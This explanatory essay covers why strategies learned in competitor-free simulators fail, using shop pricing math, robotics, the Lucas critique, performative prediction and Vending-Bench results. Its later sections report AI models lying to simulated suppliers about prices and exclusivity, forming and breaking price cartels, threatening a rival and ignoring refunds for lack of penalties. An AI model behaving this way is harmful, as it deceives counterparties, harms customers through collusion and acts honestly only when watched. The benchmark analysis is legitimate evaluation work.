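# Why strategies learned in simulators without competitors can fail in the real world

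## What goes wrong when a simulator has no competitors

A simulator is an artificial environment, usually software, in which another program, called the agent, can act and receive a score for what happens. The agent's policy, or strategy, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which the agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

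Training agents in the real world is slow and expensive and can break things, so engineers do much of it in simulators. A simulator is always simpler than the world, and some of the simplifications leave out people, firms or programs that would react to the agent. An omitted response is a reaction that would happen in the world but is missing from the simulator. Without it, an agent can learn a strategy that works only because nobody reacts. For example, a program that learns to run a shop without competitors learns to charge monopoly prices.

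*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulation as a tool for both training and testing robots before they go into the world. Leaving competitors out of a simulator can produce a bad policy in training and a misleading score in testing, even when the policy being tested was trained elsewhere. For example, a language model can take Vending-Bench, a test in which it runs a simulated vending machine, without having trained on one.

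### A shop, alone and with rivals

Suppose the sellers in a town can together sell Q bottled drinks a day at a price of 4.00 − 0.01Q dollars each, and each bottle costs the seller 1.00 dollar. An agent trained in a simulator of this town with no other sellers makes a profit of (3.00 − 0.01q)q dollars a day from q bottles. Profit peaks at 225 dollars a day, when the agent sells 150 bottles at 2.50 dollars each. Any competent learning method will reach this answer, and it is correct inside the simulator. The agent has found its market power, which is the ability to move a price to its own advantage without losing sales to a rival.

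In a real town, the policy may face a second seller who has the same costs and watches prices. When the agent posts 2.50 dollars, the rival posts 2.49, and buyers go to the rival first. The town wants 151 bottles at that price. If the rival has enough stock to sell them all, it makes 224.99 dollars a day, one cent less than the agent made in the simulator, and the agent earns nothing. If the rival has only 100 bottles, about 50 customers are left over, and the agent earns about 75 dollars from them.

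The agent could answer with 2.48, the rival with 2.47, and so on until both charge 1.01. They then split the town's customers and earn about 1.50 dollars a day each, and neither gains by cutting another cent. Each seller is then playing a best response, the policy that earns the most against the policies the others are using. A state in which everyone plays a best response is an equilibrium.

Sellers don't always compete on price. Some, such as farmers, decide how much to bring to market and take whatever price clears it. How well the same policy does then depends on the other sellers. If two copies of the agent bring 150 bottles each, the price falls to $1.00 and both earn nothing. Three copies bring 450 bottles to a town that will not take more than 400 at any price, so the price falls to zero and each copy loses its whole outlay of $150. One copy does fairly well against a rival that best-responds.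 The rival brings 75 bottles, the price settles at $1.75, and the agent earns $112.50 and the rival $56.25. In the two-firm equilibrium, each seller brings 100 bottles and earns $100. The policy from the empty simulator earns more than the equilibrium policy would because the agent's fixed commitment to 150 bottles leads the rival to bring fewer.

| Who is in the market | Agent's bottles sold | Agent's price | Agent's daily profit |
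|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else (the simulator) | 150 | 2.50 | 225.00 |
| A rival with ample stock posting 2.49 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| One more copy of the agent, choosing quantities | 150 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two more copies, choosing quantities | about 133 of the 150 it brought | 0.00 | −150.00 |
| A best-responding rival, choosing quantities | 150 | 1.75 | 112.50 |
| Two-firm equilibrium in quantities | 100 | 2.00 | 100.00 |

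The agent is the same in the first five rows. Knowing only that the simulator had no competitors is not enough to predict the damage, which depends on who the rivals are and how they compete.

In the shop example, a test without rivals can also rank policies in the wrong order. A second policy that posts 1.50 sells 250 bottles when alone and earns 125 dollars, so the test ranks it well below the policy that posts 2.50. With a seller next door at 2.49, the policy that posts 1.50 still earns 125 dollars and the other earns nothing. Aljalbout and colleagues list a statistic for this kind of problem, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. It measures whether policies that do better in the simulator also do better in the world, and would be −1 for these two policies.

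### The sim-to-real gap, and why random variation doesn't close it here

The vocabulary for this problem comes from robotics. In the early 1990s, Brooks's *Artificial Life and Real Robots* described the difficulties of moving control programs evolved in simulation onto real robots. Brooks thought it "a near certainty" that programs that worked on simulated robots would fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors are so hard to simulate accurately.

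*Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) tested whether controllers evolved in a simulator would work on a real robot. The researchers built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, using measurements of a real one. In it they evolved neural-network controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and finding a lamp. They gave the simulated sensors and motors either no random noise, the amount they had measured, or double that. After thirty runs of evolution, they loaded the controllers onto the real robot. How well the behaviour carried over depended on the noise, and it carried over very well when the noise was realistic. The evidence is limited because the researchers judged the match between simulated and real behaviour by eye, and they note that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than most robots.

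Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things that "sim-to-real gap" can mean. One is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The other, which they call the performance gap, is the difference in how a given policy does in each:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

where $J$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect. For a shop or a trader this second meaning is the one that counts. In the undercutting example it is 225 dollars a day. The distinction is useful because a crude simulator can still produce a policy that transfers well, provided that the policy doesn't lean on the parts that are crude.

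Domain randomization, probably the most popular remedy in the field, is meant to make policies rely less on the details of any one simulator. Engineers train the agent in many versions of the simulator, randomly varying friction, mass, lighting, delays and other properties. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random and deliberately unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They hoped that with enough variety in training, the real world would look like "just another variation".

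The 4.00 in the shop's demand curve could be drawn at random for each training run, anywhere between 3.00 and 5.00. If the policy is a single number of bottles, the average profit for each number is exactly what it was before, because the average draw is 4.00. The agent therefore still brings 150 bottles, and although it has trained in thousands of towns, each had only one seller.

A policy with memory can do better than that. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) treats the simulator as a set of environments, one for each setting of the hidden parameters. The policy can use its experience to work out which environment it is in and act accordingly. The paper proves that, over H steps in the real world, the gap between this policy's total reward and that of the best possible policy grows no faster than roughly the square root of H, and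 more slowly still if the environments are few and clearly distinct. For a useless policy, the gap would grow in proportion to H.

The proof assumes that the real environment is in the set. A town where a second seller sets prices in response to the agent's is not in any set of one-seller towns, no matter how widely their demand curves vary. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time, but an agent whose shop has gone bankrupt cannot return to its earlier states.

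A rival's response that the simulator omits can sometimes look like a change in one of the simulator's parameters. Suppose the agent with memory competes on quantities. It brings 150 bottles, the rival brings 75, and the price comes out at 1.75. In training, that price would have meant a poor town with a demand curve starting at 3.25, where the right quantity is 112.5 bottles. That is also the best response to a rival bringing 75. If both sellers keep adjusting, they approach 100 bottles each, so randomization has led the agent to the equilibrium without any training against rivals, although it earns less there than if it had kept bringing 150. Under price competition, the agent can't mistake the rival's response for a parameter change in this way. Even the poorest town in the training range buys 50 bottles at 2.50, so no parameter setting explains sales of zero, and what the policy does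 next is unpredictable.

Surveys describe the same limit in physics simulators. *World Models* (2026) says that randomization varies parameters within a fixed physics engine, whose structural assumptions may be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that automatic versions, which adjust the range of variation during training, can still adjust only the parameters that someone chose to randomize.

Robotics has one technique that puts a responding agent into the simulator. In adversarial training, which Aljalbout and colleagues also cover, a second agent learns to apply disturbances that destabilize the first. This agent would be a poor stand-in for a competitor, because it is rewarded for the first agent's failure. A rival seller facing 150 bottles brings 75, because that quantity earns it the most profit. An adversary that could ignore its own losses would bring 250 and drive the price to zero,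 and the only safe policy would be to bring no bottles.

### A wrong constant and an omitted response

Suppose the simulator's demand curve starts at 4.00 but the real one starts at 3.80, and there is still only one seller. The agent posts 2.50, sells 130 bottles and earns 195 dollars, which is 30 dollars less than the simulator predicted. But the most it could have earned is 196 dollars, by charging 2.40, so the wrong constant costs it a dollar a day. The agent could correct the constant from a few days of sales data, and the correction would hold whatever price it then charged.

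Friction, mass and average demand stay the same whatever policy the agent follows, even when they are hard to measure. A competitor's response, which the simulator omits, depends on that policy. The agent can measure demand perfectly on Monday and set the ideal price for it, but by Tuesday the measurement may no longer describe its sales, because the shop next door has changed its own price in response.

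In symbols, the simulator draws the next state $s_{t+1}$ (stock, cash, posted prices) from a distribution that depends on the current state and the agent's action $a_t$:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

In the world it also depends on what everybody else does, $b_t$, and they choose by policies of their own:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, b_t), \qquad b_t \sim \sigma_\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

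The subscript in $\sigma_\pi$ indicates that the others' policies have adapted to the agent's policy $\pi$, and this adaptation causes the problem. If the others did not adapt, one could average over their actions and get an equation of the same form as the simulator's, with different numbers. For example, a seller who posts 2.60 every day, whatever the agent does, is a fixed part of the agent's environment. Leaving that seller out of the simulator wouldn't distort the result, since the agent's price of 2.50 undercuts 2.60 and earns the agent its 225 dollars. The agent earns less than that once the seller undercuts it by moving to 2.49.

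Both errors can be present at once, and a fall in performance does not reveal its own cause. One way to separate them is to ask how the policy would do among real rivals who carried on as before, call their policies $\sigma_0$, and to split the gap there:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J(\pi, \sigma_\pi) = \big[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J(\pi, \sigma_0)\big] + \big[J(\pi, \sigma_0) - J(\pi, \sigma_\pi)\big]$$

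If demand in the town really starts at 3.80 and the other seller cuts its price from 2.60 to 2.49, the agent earns nothing instead of the simulated 225 dollars. The simulator's wrong constant for demand accounts for 30 dollars of the loss, and the other seller's response accounts for the remaining 195, which the agent would have earned if that seller had stayed at 2.60. People rarely measure this middle figure in real cases, so they can easily blame competitors for an ordinary modelling error, or blame a modelling error for a loss that competitors caused.

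Some simulators do contain agents that adapt, such as the one in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). Its next state depends on the actions of all agents, and each agent looks for a best response to the rest. Simulated workers gather materials, trade and build houses while a planner learns to set income tax, and they all learn at once. The workers discovered that they could pay less tax by shifting income between tax periods. Fixed workers could not have discovered this, so a tax schedule tuned on them would not have been tuned to withstand it. Despite the workers' tax avoidance, the planner's schedule beat a standard formula from tax theory by 16 percent on a measure that combines equality and productivity.

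Simulators also leave out responses outside markets, such as how people react to a robot working near them. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow set motion patterns with a few basic reactions, so a policy may learn to exploit behaviour that no real person shows. In finance, the classic omission is price impact, the way a trader's own orders move the price against the trader.

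### Why stronger optimization tends to widen the gap

A policy can score well in a simulator because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it. Training raises the score without distinguishing between the two. The effect can be strong even when the simulator's errors are pure noise. Suppose every candidate policy is worth exactly 100 dollars a day, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 dollars. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates will score about 115, the highest of 100 about 125, and the highest of 1,000 about 132. Searching more candidates widens the gap between the winner's score and its real value, even though the simulator is no less accurate.

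When a simulator leaves out rivals' responses, the resulting errors are usually more harmful than noise, because they tend to be largest where the simulated profit is highest. A high margin gives a rival a reason to respond. If the rival always undercuts by a cent, the agent's real profit is close to zero at any price, but in the simulator it earns $125 at a price of $1.50, $200 at $2.00 and $225 at $2.50. As training raises the price toward $2.50, real profit stays near zero, so each dollar of simulated improvement adds about a dollar to the error.

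If the rival instead always charges 2.49, more training can reduce the agent's real profit. A half-trained agent that charges 2.00 earns 200 dollars both in the simulator and in the real world, and one that charges 2.48 earns 224.96 in both. Further training raises the price to 2.50, which adds four cents of simulated profit and loses all of the real profit. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar problem in physical systems, where policies do very well in simulation by "abusing modeling inaccuracies". They also report experiments in which a model accurate near the high-reward region beat one with the same accuracy everywhere. For a shop, that region is the prices a competitor would most like to undercut.

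The gap can widen without doing any harm, however. In the quantity example with a best-responding rival, the agent's real profit is half its simulated profit at every quantity. It earns $62.50 instead of $125 at 50 bottles, $100 instead of $200 at 100 bottles, and $112.50 instead of $225 at 150 bottles. As training moves the agent from 50 to 150 bottles, both the gap and its real profit rise from $62.50 to $112.50. The simulator overstates profit by a factor of two but still identifies the best quantity. A large drop in profit between test and deployment therefore does not prove that a policy is bad. To judge the policy, one has to compare it with the best one available in the real world, as Chen and colleagues do, and by that measure the agent here loses nothing.

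Adding rivals during training changes which faults the search can find, but the search for faults continues. In self-play, the agent trains against copies of itself, and the finished policy may still have high exploitability, meaning that an opponent who plays the best response to it can gain a lot.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had this argument fifty years ago, with governments in place of the agent. By the early 1970s they were using large econometric models, systems of equations fitted to past data on consumption, investment, wages and prices, to simulate different tax or monetary policies and compare the results. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such comparisons were invalid because the fitted equations summarize decisions that people made under the old policy. People take policy into account when they make decisions, so a new policy changes their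 decisions and therefore the equations that describe them.

Lucas's notation is close to the one above. The standard theory described the economy as $y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$, where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the policy variables, $\varepsilon$ random shocks and $\theta$ a fixed list of numbers describing behaviour. Lucas replaced $\theta$ with $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the rule by which the government sets policy, because behaviour changes when the rule changes.

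Lucas was explicit that he was not criticizing the models' estimates, and his argument holds even if a model was exactly right before the policy changed. He did not deny that the models forecast well from one quarter to the next, but he thought that what made them good at forecasting had no bearing on whether they could compare policies. The same applies to simulators. A simulator fitted to years of sales from a town's only shop may reproduce those sales exactly, but that fit is no guide to what happens after a second shop opens.

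Lucas gave the example of an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the cost of new equipment. The leading estimates of its effect assumed that firms took every credit to be permanent, but firms that expect a credit to lapse will buy equipment earlier to get it. Assuming a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would move investment about seven times as much as the permanent-credit method implied. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and on for one, the factor was 4.5. He offered these figures as orders of magnitude and expected a more realistic treatment of delays to shrink them somewhat. In this example, the response that the estimates omitted made the policy more powerful, so leaving out reactions does not always make a policy look more effective than it is.

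Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, gives an example from American football. A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball far enough to keep it, and near its own end it nearly always kicks the ball away on the fourth. Sargent imagines a season of records in which Houston does so in practically every game, whatever the opponent and the stadium. It is safe to predict that Houston will do the same against a new team next week. But if the league started allowing six downs, nobody who knows the game would still expect a kick on the fourth. The records covered many opponents and stadiums but no change of rules, so they would no longer be a reliable guide to when Houston kicks.

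Lucas argued that people's responses to a new policy are predictable only when they understand the policy and the modeller knows how they understand it. He therefore did not think that adding reacting people to the model was enough. If a government changes policy through a series of unannounced decisions, people work out the change gradually and in ways that nobody can forecast. Adding competitors to a simulator raises the same problem, because it requires assumptions about what the competitors can see and how quickly they learn, and a wrong assumption gives the agent another flaw to exploit.

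### Performative prediction

Machine learning arrived at a general statement much later. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from predictions that alter what they predict. A bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank therefore charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so they write it as $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the model's parameters. The average loss a model suffers on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

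$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z; \theta)$$

A good model can be defined in two ways, and different models may meet each definition. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk, which takes into account the reaction each model would provoke. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from its own use. Someone who keeps retraining on fresh data will stop at a stable model, because retraining it returns the same model.

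Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Under squared-error loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model fitted to data collected before any predictions were made has θ = 0.2. Retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and on towards the stable value of 0.25. It does not reach the optimum of 0.33, where the loss is slightly lower (0.183, against 0.188 at the stable value).

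The quantity-setting shop has the same structure, but its stable and optimal policies are further apart. Suppose the agent starts with 150 bottles and retrains each week on what it sees. It sees a rival bringing 75 and moves to 112.5. The rival then moves to about 94, the agent to about 103, and they converge on 100 each. This is both the stable policy and the two-firm equilibrium, and it earns the agent 100 dollars. The optimal policy is to keep bringing 150, which takes the rival's reaction into account in advance and earns 112.50 dollars. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), likens stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never contradict the model, even though a better one may exist. A seller bringing 100 bottles who checks the sales records will correctly find that 100 is the best response to a rival bringing 100.

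The optimum matches what the agent learned in the empty simulator only by luck, because the demand curve is straight and the two sellers have the same constant cost. If the rival's bottles cost 0.70, the optimum falls to 135, but the agent still learns 150 in the empty simulator.

Retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data shift only gradually as the model changes, and they show that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions is not met. Price competition fits these conditions badly, since a one-cent change can move a seller's sales from nothing to the whole town. More recently, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a stability result that holds however the data respond to the model, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with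 Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reaches stable points with exponentially fewer rounds of deployment. The stable result in this line of work can be a mixture of models from which one is drawn at random, which for a shop would mean drawing each morning's price at random. Stability also does not guarantee a good profit, since two sellers who both charge 1.01 dollars are stable but earn only about 1.50 dollars a day.

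The framework also assumes that $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$ is fixed, so the same model must meet the same reaction whenever it is deployed. Real competitors often violate this assumption. A rival who always goes one cent lower satisfies it, but one who is still learning may answer a price of 2.50 with 2.49 this month and 2.30 the next.

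## A simulated vending machine, alone and beside rivals

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, built and runs Vending-Bench, the vending-machine test mentioned in the previous section. One version has a single seller, and another, Arena, puts several at the same location. Comparing their scores gives a rough idea of how much a modern AI system benefits from having no competitors. Both versions test finished models, so the main concern here is a misleading score rather than bad training.

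### One machine and one simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is the current single-seller version. The model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from one machine in San Francisco. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves the deliveries from storage into the machine and sets the prices. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

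Language models also play the suppliers. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), when the model wrote to a real wholesaler's address, OpenAI's GPT-4o composed the reply using what a search engine could find about that company. Version 2 made the suppliers harder to deal with. Some quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones bargain. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. So even the single-seller version has suppliers and customers who react to the model, but it has no competing sellers.

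In the original test, the models' failures mostly had little to do with markets. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, $2,218 against $844 for the one person who tried the task, but in its shortest run it failed to stock the machine, decided that the business had closed, and wrote to the FBI about the $2 daily fee. Backlund and Petersson traced many of the breakdowns to one small mistake. The model assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its delivery date, tried to restock the machine with goods that weren't there yet, and never recovered. Today's models do much better, and Andon Labs reports that the best of them keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices from suppliers. Both traits should still be useful when there is another machine next door, which is a reason to expect competition to do less damage to these scores than it did to the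 previous section's monopoly shop, whose whole advantage was its price.

### What keeps prices down when nobody else is selling

In the original paper's simulator, each product has a reference price, a base level of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. GPT-4o generates these values once and the simulator stores them. The simulator scales the base sales up or down depending on how the model's price compares with the reference price. It then multiplies the result by factors for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products. The variety factor rewards a good mix but can cut sales by up to half if there are too many products. Finally, the simulator adds random noise, rounds the result and caps it at the number of items in the machine.

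Before the noise and the cap, this amounts to roughly

$$\text{sales} = B\left(1 - e\,\frac{p - r}{r}\right) \times \text{weekday} \times \text{month} \times \text{weather} \times \text{variety}$$

where *B* is base sales, *p* the price, *r* the reference price and *e* the elasticity, written as a positive number. Backlund and Petersson describe the price factor in words, and a straight line is the simplest reading of them. For version 2, Andon Labs names the same influences on sales: price, weekday, season and weather.

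The formula has no term for another seller, so only customers' reluctance to pay keeps the price down. Suppose a bottle of soda costs the model $1.00 and has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of ten a day and an elasticity of 1.5, with the other factors all equal to 1. At $2.00, the model sells ten bottles and makes a profit of $10.00 a day. The best price is about $2.17, which raises the profit to $10.21 on slightly fewer sales. At $3.00, the model sells two or three bottles a day and the profit falls to $5.00. Above $3.33, it sells none.

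Competition has probably still influenced the rule. GPT-4o presumably bases its reference prices on real prices in its training data, which real rivals helped to set. A model that overcharges therefore loses some customers, much as it would if they knew of a cheaper shop. But the reference price stays the same whatever the model charges, like the price of the seller in the previous section who posts $2.60 every day.

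Andon Labs also says that a perfect strategy for the single-seller test would be to fill the machine with extremely valuable goods and negotiate suppliers' prices down to nothing. It estimates that a merely good strategy would yield about $63,000 a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led the leaderboard in September 2026, averaged $15,515, about a quarter of that.

A strategy like the perfect one would be very unlikely to work outside the simulator. A real wholesaler has other customers and no reason to give this one free goods, and if a machine on a San Francisco street sold very expensive items at a huge margin, other sellers would soon stock them too. Backlund and Petersson wrote that they would consider the original test saturated once models "consistently understand and leverage the underlying rules of the simulation" and earn high sums with little variation between runs. If those rules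 leave out other sellers, a model that learns to exploit them also learns to exploit the lack of competition. Current models score far below the maximum, so the lack of competition probably accounts for a smaller part of their scores than it will for a model that earns $50,000.

Some models have already gotten lower prices by lying to the simulated suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price the first supplier had refused to give it, and the second supplier matched the invented price. According to the fan site Claude World, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 40 percent off by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from one supplier, when it also bought from others. Human wholesalers fall for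 bluffs too, but a supplier who deals with the same buyer for years has more chances to find out, and a buyer known for lying may get worse terms everywhere.

### Three models, alone and side by side

In Arena, each model runs its own machine at the same location as the others. The models can email one another, trade goods and send payments, but each is scored on its own balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that customers there "almost always pick the cheapest options". A model that kept the $2.17 soda price from the single-seller test would lose most of its soda sales to a machine charging $2.16, the undercutting problem described in the previous section.

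In September 2026, Andon Labs ran three new models in both tests: GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Grok 4.7 from xAI, and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model ran alone six times, and then all three competed in four Arena games.

| Model | Final balance alone (dollars) | Final balance in Arena (dollars) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | 10,530 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | 7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | 8,094 | 12% |

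These falls are mild compared with the shop example, where two sellers who undercut each other all the way down went from $225 a day to about $1.50. Here, every model still finished with more than fifteen times its starting money. None of the three took part in a price cartel in these games, so collusion doesn't explain why the falls were mild.

Limited stock may partly explain this. A vending machine holds few items (the original had twelve slots), so the cheapest machine can sell out, and the remaining customers can then buy from the next cheapest. In the shop example, a seller still earned $75 when its cheaper rival had only 100 bottles. The models' skill with suppliers also carries over to competition, because a model that buys cheaply can match a rival's price and still make a profit.

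The size of the customer pool matters even more, and it needs checking before anyone attributes the falls to competition. If three machines share the customers of one, each model's sales can drop by two-thirds without any price changing. If Arena triples the number of customers along with the number of machines, no model loses sales until a rival cuts prices or runs a better machine. Andon Labs' short description of Arena mentions only a shared location, which is compatible with both. The balances are also inconclusive. They fell by 12 to 27 percent, much less than two-thirds, which seems to favour the larger pool. But the three machines together finished with $26,554, far below the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a single machine could earn. A model on its own may therefore miss most of its potential revenue, in which case three could share one pool without taking many sales from each other.

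Even with that settled, the falls would not measure a sim-to-real gap in the sense of the previous section, where the same policy runs in both places. A model in Arena can change its strategy in response to its rivals. A strategy chosen for an empty market and used unchanged in a crowded one would probably do worse than one that could adapt. Claude Opus 4.8 came close to testing this in May 2026. It priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, justifying this in its notes as "premium positioning". A high price loses some customers under the single-seller rule but nearly all of them in Arena. This isn't clear evidence, though, because Opus 4.8 also ran its machine badly when alone: it often left the machine mostly empty and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

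Andon Labs could separate these effects with one more set of runs, in which a model works beside machines that follow a fixed list of prices. The model's balances in those runs would supply the middle figure described in the previous section, and would split each fall into the part caused by having neighbours at all and the part caused by the neighbours' reactions.

Chance could also have affected these numbers substantially. Andon Labs' leaderboard gives margins of $373 to $2,094 for its ten best solo averages. Opus 5.5's fall of $1,141 could easily be luck, while GPT-6 Sol's fall of $3,898 is harder to attribute to luck. A good game for one machine tends to be a bad one for the machines beside it, so the four Arena games are not four separate measurements of each model. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page republishes the solo scores from Andon Labs' own leaderboard, so it does not provide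 an outside check on them.

### Whether competition changes the ranking

Andon Labs thinks the two tests gave consistent results in September. GPT-6 Sol finished well ahead in both and won three of the four games. Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 swapped second and third place, but only $164 separated them in Arena. On this evidence, competition lowers the scores more than it changes the ranking, and someone who only wants to know which model runs the best shop could use the cheaper single-seller test.

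Earlier rounds are less reassuring. Alone, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619. In the Arena round of July 2026 the order was the other way round, with about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to a Japanese report on TechFeed. That is a fall of roughly 37 percent for Opus 5 and 23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. (TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives $11,182 as the result of the competitive runs, but that figure is Opus 5's average when alone.)

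The same thing seems to have happened in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays this claim from a post by Sam Altman. But on the single-seller leaderboard, Opus 4.7 has $10,937 and GPT-5.5 only $7,524. Altman is not a neutral source, since he heads OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

In both rounds that have balances from both tests, the model that did best alone had the largest percentage drop in its balance when it faced rivals, among the models with scores from both. In September the gap between the highest and lowest balances also halved, from $5,193 to $2,600. Some of this would happen even without competition, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually a little lucky, as in the earlier example of the 100-dollar policies, and luck doesn't carry over to the next test. The rest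 may be a real effect of rivals, who can take more from a model with high margins than from one that was never earning much. Three rounds with a handful of games in each are too few to show how much each explanation contributes. Either way, a lead of a few thousand dollars in the single-seller test is weak evidence about which model will win against rivals.

### Price floors and cartels

In the July runs, GPT-5.6 Sol also broke a pricing agreement that it had proposed. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), all three models were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. After the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

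At the price floor of $2.15, each seller makes 65 cents a bottle. If the three split the customers evenly, each earns an average of about 22 cents for every customer who arrives. A seller that drops to $2.14 makes 64 cents a bottle but takes nearly all the customers while its stock lasts, so it earns almost three times as much. The others have the same incentive, so such a floor tends to collapse unless somebody can punish the seller that breaks it.

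The collapse of the price floor did not necessarily make prices competitive. The undercutting price of $2.14 is still 43 percent above what the models paid, and sellers who have just fought a price war have a good reason to try another agreement. The models did so repeatedly. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Andon Labs later counted that Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in each of six Arena games. At one point it recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but still proposed price floors and ways of dividing up the products.

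Cartels had appeared in Arena well before July. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into an agreement on standard prices, and Futurism reported that bottled water went up to $3. In May, Opus 4.8 agreed with its competitors to raise the price of its main drinks by about 34 percent, and noted a little later that the collusion had "held perfectly". When a seller called Eastport departed from the agreed prices, Opus 4.8 warned that it and its partner had much more money in reserve and that Eastport would run out first in a price war. Such a threat can keep prices up when sellers would otherwise undercut each other by a cent.

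A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described five Arena games in which Claude Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It finished behind both of the other models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol won while breaking far fewer truces than Opus 5. A high Arena score evidently doesn't depend on colluding, though a model that stays out of a cartel can profit from it by selling just below the cartel's price.

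Arena includes one of the reactions missing from the single-seller test, but it leaves out two others that help keep real prices down. One is the arrival of new sellers, since Arena fixes the list of sellers at the start. On a real street, if a cartel charged $3 for water, somebody would have a reason to install another machine and charge $2, and the cartel would have no control over the newcomer.

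The other missing reaction is law enforcement. In the July runs a model could report a competitor to the management, but every report got the same automatic answer, "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. The models' notes suggest that this lack of enforcement affects their behavior. Opus 4.8 once turned down collusion because it was "probably against the rules", but another time went ahead after reasoning that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate their prices. Andon Labs observes that it seemed to decline such deals more from fear of the consequences than on ethical grounds. Opus 5 reasoned similarly about refunds. In one run it decided to ignore customers' emails because it saw no clear penalty, and over six games it paid out $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. A regulator that sometimes imposed a heavy fine might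 well change how the models handle collusion and refunds, and therefore their Arena scores.

Adding rivals to a simulator therefore doesn't guarantee competitive prices, because the result depends on the rivals. In September, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, and the market had no cartels. If Andon Labs had used Opus 5 instead, the same simulator would probably have had some, and GPT-6 Sol would have earned a different balance with the same skill at running a shop. An Arena score describes how a model did against particular opponents, most of which will be obsolete within a year. The models' agreements are easy to spot because they make them by email in plain words. The pricing algorithms that economists study can't communicate this way, so any high prices they produce are harder to explain.

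### Scripted rivals and a crowd of rivals

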